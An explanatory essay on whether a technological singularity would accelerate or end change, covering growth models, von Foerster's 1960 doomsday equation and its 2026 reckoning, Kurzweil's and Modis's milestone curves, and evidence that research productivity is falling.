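# Would a technological singularity speed up change or end it? What running out of things to invent would mean

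## What do people mean by a singularity and by an end to change?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period when technology advances so quickly that it transforms human affairs. Mathematicians developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and futurists and science-fiction writers later spread it without settling on one definition. Most people who use the phrase mean change that keeps getting faster. Some mean that change speeds up to a brief peak, then slows because people or their machines have found most of what there is to find. If this second group is right, the centuries after a singularity could bring fewer inventions than the century before it.

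### How the word entered the debate

Discussions of the singularity usually start with an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs "as we know them" could not continue. Ulam gave no date or mechanism. Just before the remark about a singularity, he reported a different worry of von Neumann's, that people might lose interest in abstract science: "the present curiosities in science may cease". Ulam did not link the two remarks, and later writers have mostly quoted the one about acceleration.

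The statistician Irving John Good proposed a mechanism. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) imagined a machine that could design a better machine, and predicted that people would then hand every problem of science and technology over to machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

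Good meant by that phrase that humans would no longer have to do the inventing, not that invention would end. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. He thought invention would speed up after the last human invention. Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* that people now often use "singularity" for this intelligence explosion alone.

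Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made the word popular. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human, and that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He considered the arrival of superhuman minds the essence of the singularity, and thought von Neumann had been talking only about ordinary progress. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at zero. Vinge wanted the word to carry that sense of lost regularity, along with the sense from physics of a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. Vinge (2005) said that nothing need become infinite, though the mathematical meaning leads many readers to assume that something must.

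Vinge also described what he expected if no singularity came. Engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, performance curves would flatten, and the result would look like a golden age and also be "an end of progress". He noted that Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, had predicted a very similar future on other grounds. According to reviews by Dickerson and Delbruck, Stent's *The Coming of the Golden Age* argues that progress has accelerated for millennia, that it must have an upper limit, and that the limit is near. Stent's main reason was psychological. He thought that progress makes people secure, and that secure people raise children who feel less need to master the world.

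So Vinge treated a singularity and an end of progress as alternatives. Other writers put the singularity first and the slowdown after it.

### Nine meanings

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg sorted uses of the term into nine meanings and complained that writers, including Vinge, mix them. Six concern causes or consequences. "Self-improving technology" is technology that speeds up the making of better technology. The "intelligence explosion" is Good's loop. The "emergence of superintelligence" is the arrival of smarter-than-human minds at any pace. A "prediction horizon" is a date beyond which people today cannot foresee events. A "phase transition" is a shift to a new form of organisation, such as machine minds succeeding humanity. In a "complexity disaster", growing interconnection raises both the payoffs and the instability of a system until a crisis forces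 it to work differently.

The remaining three (accelerating change, infinite progress and the inflexion point) describe the shape of progress over time, and each has a corresponding growth curve.

Accelerating change is change whose rate keeps rising. Ray Kurzweil is the idea's best-known advocate. Accelerating change usually involves at least exponential growth, which is growth by a constant percentage in each period. Something that grows by 10 per cent a year doubles about every seven years, however large it already is, but it never becomes infinite. An exponential curve also has no special point, so anyone who puts a date on a singularity of this kind needs a further claim, such as that machines will pass human ability that year.

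Infinite progress is the idea that the rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in a finite time. It requires something like hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises with size. In the simplest case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes four years, the next ones take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight years. Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought this plausible as a forecast. The possible exception he named was the physicist Frank Tipler, who proposed that a collapsing universe would reach infinite information at its final moment. Sandberg still kept this meaning on his list because many growth models reach infinity at a finite date, and critics use this to dismiss the subject as unphysical. He replied that theories of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists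 treat as marking where the theory stops applying. An infinity in a growth model is likewise a sign that some factor missing from the model will become dominant before that date. That factor could well be a limit that slows growth.

Logistic growth starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling, tracing an S-shaped curve. Sandberg wrote it for knowledge as

X′ = r(K − X)X

where X is what people know, X′ is the speed at which it grows, K is the ceiling on what anyone can know, and r is a constant. While X is small, the bracket hardly changes and growth is nearly exponential. As X approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth dies away. The product of the bracket and X is largest when X is exactly half of K. That is the inflexion point, the moment of fastest change.

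All three curves in the table below start at 1. The exponential curve doubles every period, the hyperbolic curve takes four periods to double for the first time, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Period | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic | Speed of the logistic curve (gain per period) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 13.9 | 8.3 |
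| 6 | 64 | 4 | 39.3 | 16.5 |
| 7 | 128 | 8 | 56.4 | 17.0 |
| 8 | 256 | infinite | 72.1 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | none | 91.2 | 5.6 |
| 12 | 4,096 | none | 97.6 | 1.6 |

Early on, it is hard to tell from the numbers which curve growth is following. At period 2 the exponential and logistic figures are almost the same, though the exponential curve has no ceiling and the logistic curve will level off at 100. The hyperbolic curve looks the slowest of the three right up to period 7, one period before it goes to infinity.

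### The singularity as a peak

The plainest definition of the singularity as an inflexion point comes from the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists that formed around the magazine *Extropy*, founded in 1988. Munafo's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* reproduces the answer by two members, Dani Eder and Peter McCluskey, to the question "What is the Singularity?" They described a feedback loop in which a technology such as farming supports more people, and more people thinking leads to the next discovery sooner. They then expected growth to slow as technology neared fundamental limits, such as the speed of light. They concluded that "there will be a time at which technological progress will be most rapid", and called this "a singular event in the sense that it happens once in human history".

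The reasoning has a gap, because a slowdown alone does not show that anyone is near a ceiling. A speed that rises and later falls must have a highest value, but it can peak several times, with long lulls in between. Richard Dickerson, a chemist, made much the same point against Stent. After people first domesticated plants and animals, around 9000 BC, farming technology stabilized, and the life of most peasants in 1700 would not have seemed strange to an early Neolithic farmer. An observer in 5000 BC who saw invention slowing might have concluded that the great age of discovery was over.

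The idea of a single peak is older than the Extropians. In *The Step to Man*, the University of Chicago biophysicist John Platt (1965) suggested that his own generation might be living through the fastest change in the whole evolution of humanity, "either past or to come". He compared technical progress with a colony of bacteria, which keeps doubling until it begins to exhaust its food. He argued that the race for speed around the Earth was over, since travel had gone from the horse to the jet and a traveller at about 17,000 miles an hour is in orbit. Sixty years on, airliners still cruise at roughly the 600 miles an hour he gave for them. His forecast for computers was much less accurate. He saw the speed of light as a nearby limit, reported that designers expected a further improvement of 10 or 100 times, and doubted that even dramatic advances would alter daily life as much as computers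 already had. The speed of light is a real limit, but computers have since improved by far more than 100 times.

Sandberg's version is about knowledge. If the universe is only finitely complex, it may hold a finite number of useful facts, and each new one will be harder to find than the last. The singularity would then be the historically very brief period between having almost no technology and having nearly all of it.

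### What could stop, and what could carry on

People who talk about an "end to change" often confuse the level of technology with the speed at which it rises. In the table, the logistic curve is 25 times higher at period 12 than at period 2, but it is rising more slowly. People living at period 12 would have the most advanced technology in history but see very little of it improve from one year to the next.

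Careful people can also disagree about whether change is speeding up because they measure the same data differently. The logistic curve gains about 3 points between periods 0 and 2 and about 25 between periods 4 and 6, which is a sharp acceleration when measured in points. In percentage terms its growth slows, because the curve nearly quadruples over the first interval and does not quite triple over the second.

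They may also be measuring different things, as Platt's airliners can illustrate. A capability is something a technology lets people do, as distinct from the designs that could do it, and the capability of crossing an ocean at 600 miles an hour has barely changed since 1965. Novelty, the appearance of something of a kind nobody has seen before, has continued in engines, materials and ways of selling tickets. Economic growth, the rise in the total worth of what people produce, has continued too, since far more people now fly. Change in the broadest sense includes all of this, along with things that are neither new nor useful, such as an airline dropping a route. A traveller and a person living under the flight path may disagree about whether flying has added value, in the sense of making lives go better.

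Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, preferred the term "technological development" to "progress" because a growing stock of capabilities need not make things better. He added that having a capability does not determine how, or whether, people will use it. Conversely, Sandberg allowed that other forms of value might go on growing after knowledge had reached its ceiling. Platt expected the structure of society to settle into a steady state while the arts and education flourished, and he saw "no end to the increase of knowledge". The claim that one kind of change will end is therefore weaker than the claim that all change will end.

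Technological change could also end while there is still plenty to invent. In Vinge's golden age, engineers cannot manage the complexity, and in Stent's, people stop caring enough to try. Bostrom considered a stable political system that preserves the status quo by surveilling and controlling its population. Any of these could halt technology far short of what physics allows. The Extropians' slowdown, by contrast, happens because technology approaches that limit, a condition later writers call technological maturity.

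Rapid progress today is no evidence against a later halt. On the logistic curve, technology is improving faster than ever at period 6 but barely improving by period 12. Someone at period 6 could not learn from a proof that a ceiling exists how far away it was, or whether the fastest years were still to come.

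## Can growth run to infinity by a certain date?

Even in an ordinary equation, growth can reach infinity by a fixed date if its percentage rate rises strongly enough with size. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted an equation of this kind to the history of world population, and it reached infinity in November 2026. That month has now passed, so we can check how long the equation matched the actual population and what happened when it stopped matching.

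### One equation, three kinds of growth

Many models of knowledge that Sandberg reviewed come down to one equation:

X′ = gX^φ

In the equation X′ = gX^φ, X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, and g is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps people find more. Dividing both sides by X gives the percentage growth rate, gX^(φ − 1). As knowledge accumulates, that rate rises if φ is above 1, stays constant if φ is 1, and falls if φ is below 1.

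Suppose that X starts at 1 and g is 0.02, so that knowledge initially grows by 2 per cent a year whatever φ is.

| Years from the start | φ = 2 | φ = 1 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| 40 | 5 | 2.23 | 1.96 |
| 49 | 50 | 2.66 | 2.22 |
| 50 | infinite | 2.72 | 2.25 |
| 100 | none | 7.39 | 4 |
| 200 | none | 54.6 | 9 |

If φ is 2, growth is hyperbolic. Knowledge doubles in the first 25 years and becomes infinite after 50. If φ is 1, growth is exponential, and knowledge doubles about every 35 years. If φ is 0.5, the first doubling takes 41 years, the second 59 and the third 83. The growth rate falls to 1 per cent by year 100 and keeps falling, but knowledge still grows without limit.

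Any value of φ above 1 produces an infinity, but a small error in estimating φ can shift the predicted date by centuries. In this example the infinity arrives after 1/(0.02 × (φ − 1)) years, which is 500 years if φ is 1.1 and 5,000 if it is 1.01.

Sandberg found that economists who publish growth models usually choose equations that exclude the explosive case, because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Some also require that knowledge did not start from nothing at a definite moment in the past. That second rule excludes every φ below 1. With φ at 0.5, knowledge in the example would have been zero a century before the start. Only φ = 1 satisfies both rules. Sandberg thought this a poor reason to believe that growth is exponential, since a simplified model need not hold for all time.

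The objection is fair, but it gives no positive reason to think φ is above 1. Sandberg reports that even Kurzweil found an exponent above 1 hard to justify in theory.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer offered a justification in 1993, based on population. His model has three parts. Output depends on technology, A, and on the number of people, L, but doubling the number of people less than doubles the output. Output per person stays at subsistence level, because any improvement in technology feeds extra people and leaves nobody richer. Finally, technology grows according to

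A′ = BLA

where B is a constant. Larger populations contain more inventors (hence L), and inventors build on what already exists (hence A).

If the population never changed, the last equation would be the φ = 1 case, and technology would grow exponentially. But better technology supports more people, and more people improve technology faster. Putting the three parts together gives

L′ = [B(1 − α)/α]L²

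where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how quickly extra people run into diminishing returns. This is the φ = 2 case with people in place of knowledge. A population of 200 million grows at twice the percentage rate of a population of 100 million. The exponent for technology works out at 1/α, which is always above 1, so technology reaches infinity on the same date as population.

Kremer tested this against history and found that the growth rate of world population had been roughly proportional to its size. This supports the equation more than the explanation about inventors, because quite different explanations lead to the same equation. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, lists several, including one that other researchers devised for speculative bubbles, in which rising prices attract money that raises prices further. Yakovenko,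 a physicist, attributes the fast growth of population since about 1700 to fossil fuels.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot reached almost the same equation three decades before Kremer, by thinking about cooperation. They published it in *Doomsday*, which appeared in *Science* on 4 November 1960. Von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist known for cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, and Mora and Amiot were his students.

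Von Foerster and his students began with the usual assumption that crowding slows population growth. This leads to logistic growth, and it works for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, which compete with one another for food. But people can talk, and so form coalitions. If the coalitions grow large enough, the whole population in effect plays a single game against nature, and adding people may strengthen its side. Von Foerster's group therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, and estimated from the data how much it rose.

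The data were 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The researchers had thrown out any estimate that seemed merely to copy another. The curve that fitted best was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ (tau) is the number of years left until "doomsday", the moment when N becomes infinite. Because 0.99 is so close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining years halve. In the terms used above, φ is about 2.01. The estimates typically lay about 7 per cent off the curve, which is close for figures covering some hundred generations and several technological revolutions.

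The fit put doomsday at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The decimal corresponds to mid-November 2026, but the margin runs from about May 2021 to May 2032, which is too wide to single out a day. Von Foerster chose November 13, his birthday. According to a retrospective in *Science*, quoted at length in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), he told *The New York Times* that he had looked for a suitable date near the centre of the range and found a Friday the thirteenth. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, interviewed the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen on that day, and Cohen called the date a joke that the science did not support.

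The joke had a serious argument behind it. Von Foerster and his students calculated that, using the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards and found that the human population would have been a single person about 200 billion years ago, which is many times the age of the universe. They explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning in the distant past, so they knew the formula could not be extended indefinitely in that direction.

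"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" predicted that future generations would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. It argued that technology had always kept up with population growth and would continue to do so for at least three more generations. To prevent overcrowding, it proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. This would have meant cutting the 1960 birth rate to about half, or slightly more than two children per family.

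MacEachern (2026) recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* how the article became a sensation in newspapers around the world. Demographers pointed out that a population cannot double in less time than a baby takes to develop. Under the formula, each doubling takes about half the time remaining, so the doubling time falls below nine months in the first half of 2025. The curve had to fail by then at the latest, whatever people did. Two years after publication, the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that events would show the forecast to be unreliable in record time.

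### When the population left the curve

Dorn was wrong about the timing. In *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern found the formula remarkably accurate until around 1993, halfway to the predicted doomsday. After that, the real population fell further and further below the formula's figures. The formula gives more than 25 billion people for 2020. DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the population at about 8.3 billion in October 2026, a month before the predicted date.

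Sandberg dates the departure from the curve much earlier, to about 1970. Both dates are reasonable, because the earlier one is based on the speed of growth and the later one on the total. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just after the article came out. Under the formula, growth would have kept accelerating, from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to nearly 3 per cent by 1993. But the real population was somewhat above the curve in the 1960s and 1970s, and the curve did not overtake it until the 1990s. Anyone who checked only the total would therefore have thought the formula sound for some twenty years after growth stopped accelerating.

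People had begun to have fewer children, even though they could afford to feed more. This contradicted the second part of Kremer's model, in which population grows with every gain in output. Without a central mechanism to control population (a "peoplo-stat"), families have reduced the global birth rate to slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is about the cut that von Foerster and his students had asked for.

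If population stops responding to output, Kremer's model reduces to A′ = BLA with a steady L, so technology grows exponentially, improving at a constant percentage rate. A world that leaves the hyperbolic curve in this way may still be far from the limit of what it can invent. Its technology could accelerate again if people found another way to turn output into researchers, such as AI.

Writers looking back in 2026 disagreed about whether the forecast had failed or had never been a forecast. The economist Javier Birchenall, in a commentary in *Science* quoted by Slashdot, treated it as a warning against extrapolating from an exceptional period of history. Luis Rocha (2026) replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that Birchenall had missed the irony. Von Foerster had told Rocha that he wanted to show how hopeless it is to expect an unchanging model to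 hold, and to urge people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. The article partly supports Rocha. Its subtitle says population will approach infinity if it grows as it had for two millennia, and its last page discusses how to prevent that. But von Foerster and his coauthors also claimed that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and they expressed considerable confidence in the reasoning behind the squeeze.

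The margin of five and a half years is misleading in either reading, because it assumes the curve is right and measures only how precisely the estimates fix the date. Even if the curve is right, the margin may be too narrow. Yakovenko cites a later study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who used data up to 2000 and tried curves that reach infinity in 2030, 2040 and 2050. Each date gave a usable fit, with only a modest change in the exponent.

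### What replaces the infinity

Yakovenko refitted the whole population record, from 10,000 BC to 2023, by plotting one divided by the population. If population follows a hyperbola, this value falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date when population would become infinite. The data follow a steep straight line only from about 1700 to 2000. Growth over the earlier millennia was much slower and needs a different curve. The steep line, if extended, reaches zero in 2030, close to the original forecast, but after 2000 the data bend away from it and stay above zero.

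To describe the bend, Yakovenko added a cutoff that keeps the inverse population from ever reaching zero. Instead of going to infinity, the curve then peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The cutoff has little effect on the earlier part of the curve. With his fitted constants, it lowers the curve by about 2 per cent in 1900, a difference that estimates of world population for that year are hardly accurate enough to reveal, and by about 30 per cent in 2000.

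Yakovenko's peak is much less certain than his straight line. The United Nations expects population to grow until the mid-2080s, and the 8.3 billion people alive in October 2026 already exceed his maximum, although he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the UN's. The steep decline after 2030 comes from the formula he chose, which makes the fall a near mirror image of the rise. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier applied a similar cutoff to the speed of growth rather than to population, which turns the infinity into a plateau. Yakovenko rejects that version because it puts the fastest growth at the date of the infinity, around 2030, when the number of people added each year had already passed its peak by the early 2000s. This is evidence against Kapitza's formula, but population could still level off for other reasons.

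A ceiling has much the same effect on the knowledge equation. Multiplying the speed by (1 − X/100) in the table's φ = 2 case sets a ceiling of 100. Knowledge then reaches 2 after 25.4 years instead of 25, and 10 after 46.2 years instead of 45. Someone would need very good measurements to notice the difference during the first four decades. Growth is fastest in about year 52, when X is two-thirds of the way to the ceiling, and by year 55 almost nothing is left to find. With a ceiling of 1,000, growth is fastest within four months of year 50.

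Infinite progress and the inflexion point seem to be the most opposed senses of "singularity", but they can come from nearly the same equation and fall on nearly the same date. A forecaster who extrapolates the early data to infinity in year 50 may be right about when change is fastest in history but wrong about what follows, because change slows after an inflexion point.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation to a more general growth equation. The approximation holds only while the feedback from population to growth is weak, so it fails near the infinity, where the population is so large that the feedback is strong. The more general equation grows even faster and reaches infinity sooner, so whatever stops the growth must be something that neither equation includes.

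Models that do include outside factors give a range of outcomes. The political scientist Rein Taagepera combined population, technology and non-renewable resources in a model that also grows hyperbolically at first. If resources run short, population levels off and then probably declines. If population becomes large while resources remain, growth stays very fast but never becomes infinite. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, modelling cities, found that explosive growth ends in collapse when resources run out, unless an innovation lifts the limit and starts a new cycle. Each cycle has to be shorter than the last, so innovations must come faster and faster. Early growth looks alike in all these models, so a model that fits it well can't be used to predict whether a plateau, a collapse or a new burst of growth will follow.

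## Does history show change speeding up or slowing down?

World population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s, but technology may have kept accelerating. This is harder to check because there is no agreed way to measure technological progress. Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis both tried to measure it using the dates of major turning points. They used some of the same data but made opposite forecasts. Other researchers have looked for things they could count directly, such as how many people it takes to improve a computer chip.

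### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technological progress speeds up because people use each generation of tools to make the next, and because they spend more on improving a technology once it becomes cost-effective. He expected these two effects to make the percentage growth rate itself rise.

Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, a method such as shrinking transistors gives exponential growth until its potential is used up, and then people switch to another method. His best evidence came from computing, where he plotted how much speed $1,000 would buy on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies in turn: mechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950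 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and another method to take over. If he is right, the levelling off of one technology is very weak evidence that technology as a whole is slowing down.

The computing record is good evidence about computing, but Kurzweil claimed more broadly that the overall rate of progress doubles about every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (That figure treats each decade as if it ran entirely at the speed reached at its end. Smooth doubling gives about 15,000.) He expected a century's worth in the first 25 years. Those years have passed, but the claim cannot be checked because there is no unit for measuring overall progress.

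### The chart of milestones

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil supported the general claim with charts of milestones running from the early universe or the origin of life to the present. Each point shows how long ago an event happened and how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with billions of years between the earliest events and decades between the latest.

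Kurzweil took one version of the chart from Modis's data. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explained that he had collected 302 turning points from fifteen timelines, including Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. He sorted them into periods that grow longer further back in time and treated each cluster as one milestone, which gave 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet. He acknowledged that only twelve of the timelines were independent, that one consisted of his own guesses, and that another was a biology professor's class assignment.

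Kurzweil called the trend exponential. When the historian Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, refitted the milestones, he found that it was hyperbolic. If y is the number of milestones per year and t is the calendar year, the best fit is

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

which reaches infinity in 2029. Korotayev then tried a list that the physicist Alexander Panov had compiled in Moscow without knowing of Modis's work. The two men had no source in common, and for long stretches of prehistory their lists hardly match. Panov's list nevertheless gave almost the same equation, with the infinity in 2027. Both fits were nearly perfect, and both dates are close to von Foerster's. Korotayev concluded that the development of life and society had followed one simple law for four billion years.

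The apparent acceleration may come from how people choose events. Suppose that someone in the year 2000 lists one event from 1,024 years ago, one from 512, one from 256 and so on. Each interval is half of the time remaining until 2000, so the rate is exactly 2 / (2000 − t), whatever the events are. This is very nearly Korotayev's equation. People tend to divide the remote past into ages and the recent past into decades, and Modis's ever longer periods encourage the same pattern. Two people working independently but sharing this habit will get similar curves, with the rate becoming infinite near the date when they made their lists.

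The exact date also depends on the method. Panov's own calculation from his list put the infinity in 2004. Korotayev thought the date marked an inflexion point rather than an infinity, and that the slowdown had begun some decades earlier, as it had with population.

### Modis's bell-shaped curve

Modis used the dates of milestones to estimate how much change each one brought, by assuming that all the milestones were equally important. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Under his assumption, the change is therefore inversely proportional to that time, so a milestone followed by another after 50 years brings twice as much change as one followed by another after 100 years.

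Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, fitted an exponential curve to these amounts, and also the bell-shaped curve that shows the speed of logistic growth. He preferred the bell-shaped curve and concluded that the rate of change had already reached its maximum. In the 2012 account, the logistic fit puts the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078. The exponential fit puts milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinitely many by the early 2020s. Infinitely many can fit into a limited time because Modis plotted change against milestone number instead of year, so the exponential fit makes each interval a little under half the one before.

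Modis (2020) checked the forecasts in an update also titled *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential forecast now had milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none in those years. He took this as confirmation that there was no need for a singularity.

It is strong evidence against a curve that was due to reach infinity in the early 2020s, but Kurzweil claimed only that the rate doubles every decade. That claim can be tested against the same list. If the rate doubled every decade, and the Internet (around 1995) was the next milestone after the transistor (around 1951), about seven more should have followed by 2025. Modis counted one, though Kurzweil's supporters might well name seven, perhaps starting with smartphones, gene editing, mRNA vaccines and cheap solar power.

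The one Modis counted was AI. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast, and refitted the curve to human history alone. The table gives the dates from the fuller of his two data sets.

| Milestone | Year | Years until the next |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1458 | 311 |
| Industrial revolution | 1769 | 127 |
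| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1896 | 55 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1951 | 44 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | 29 (forecast) |
| Next milestone (forecast) | 2052 | 40 (forecast) |
| The one after (forecast) | 2092 | 71 (forecast) |

His second data set puts the next milestone in 2050. He suggested that it might combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

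Every interval that has ended is shorter than the one before it. The intervals have shrunk less steeply since the mid-twentieth century, which gives Modis some support, but by his own measure change was still accelerating when AI arrived. The lengthening intervals are all forecasts. If a milestone of the same rank comes before 2051, the intervals will still be shrinking. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) is more cautious and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

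### Which events count

In 2012 Modis pointed out that people know more about recent events and forget all but a few of the distant ones, and that this alone could explain why milestones seem to crowd into recent times. A woman had told him that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years.

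In 2025 Modis replied to his own doubt, arguing that the greatest milestones should survive in memory. He added that his curve depends mainly on the six most recent milestones, which span too short a time for people to have forgotten anything of that rank. This answers the worry about forgetting, but not the worry that people overrate what is new. Milestone 14 now includes social media, which he had doubted in 2012. The curve's dependence on six milestones also means that six points largely determine its three adjustable constants.

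Modis also had no neutral way to choose the events. He wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates, but only a few scientists contributed, mostly by adding one or two events to a list he showed them. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the 128 events in the new data, and Modis checked and edited those. Because a language model is trained on what people have written, its suggestions are likely to reflect their views about which events matter.

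Assuming that all milestones are equally important gives odd results. It implies that the cluster with electricity, the telephone, the car and the aeroplane caused about half as much change as the Internet and the human genome, simply because the next milestone came after 55 years instead of 28. It also implies that the wheel and writing, which were followed by more than 2,000 years without a new milestone, caused little more than 1 per cent as much change as the Internet.

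The energy historian Vaclav Smil argued in *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005) that the decades before the First World War saw the greatest technical break in history, and he has called the 1880s the most inventive decade. In those ten years, engineers built the first public power stations, the modern steam turbine, practical transformers, the alternating-current motor and the first petrol cars, and Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves. Smil judges an invention by whether later technology still depends on it. Steam turbines still generate much of the world's electricity, which is still transmitted as alternating current.

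Smil's test is biased toward old inventions, the opposite of memory's bias, because only old inventions have had time to become foundations of daily life. Some of these inventions could also happen only once. After cities had electric light, later improvements to lighting could hardly have mattered as much, however clever. Still, his case shows that if we judge inventions by how much daily life rests on them, the fastest change may be well in the past.

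### Finding the ceiling from half a curve

Modis and Kurzweil agree that individual methods follow S-shaped curves, each giving way to the next, but they disagree about whether the series as a whole also has a ceiling. Modis held that small S-curves always sit inside a larger one that also levels off. But Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, had written that a logistic curve should be used only when something multiplies to fill a limited space. Fitting one to milestones therefore assumes that the space of inventions is limited, which is the point in dispute.

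Modis's theoretical argument for a peak comes from physics. Black coffee with cream on top is easy to describe, and so is the coffee once fully mixed, but the swirls in between are complicated. He suggests that society's complexity also rises and then falls as disorder increases. He concedes that the link he draws between complexity and disorder does not hold in general. Even if it held for societies, we could not use it to work out when complexity would peak.

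We can't tell from a good fit either. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) explains that S-shaped curves other than the logistic need not rise fastest at half their ceiling. It finds that estimates of the midpoint may be trustworthy, but only when there is independent evidence of the ceiling. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports that some researchers trust no estimate of a ceiling made before the midpoint. Modis believed the curve was symmetric, so he concluded in 2012 that if change in the universe peaked in the 1990s, the universe has about another 15 billion years to go.

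Modis estimated the error using tens of thousands of simulated fits. If the data cover about half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling should be within 20 per cent of the true one, at 95 per cent confidence. We can rely on that margin only if we already know that the data cover about half the curve. He also warned that fitting programs put the ceiling as low and as early as the data allow.

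A curve he fitted to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 predicted that they would level off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths, and in the mid-1990s they did. But in 2012 he predicted that Internet use would level off at 72 per cent of Americans, and at 33 per cent of people outside the United States and the European Union, until a new wave of growth began after about a decade. By the early 2020s more than 90 per cent of Americans and about two-thirds of the world's people were online. His ceiling for world population depends heavily on the period he uses. The curve fitted to figures since 1950 levels off soon after 9 billion, while the one fitted to the past two thousand years levels off at 1.75 trillion, nearly 200 times as high.

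### Counting researchers and concepts

Economists avoid the problem of choosing milestones by asking how much effort a given improvement takes. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from a simple identity:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Research productivity is the percentage improvement per researcher. For decades, chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a given area about every two years, but by the end of the period, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the fall in productivity at 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it about every ten years. Bloom and his coauthors found that research productivity also fell in every other industry, product and group of firms they examined.

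One reply is that percentage growth is a demanding standard for research productivity. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* challenges the expectation that a constant number of people should produce exponential growth. It counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, which makes chips more than 30 million times as dense. The next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined. So although productivity has fallen sharply in percentage terms, and there are now 18 times as many researchers, each one adds over a million times as much density as a researcher did at the start.

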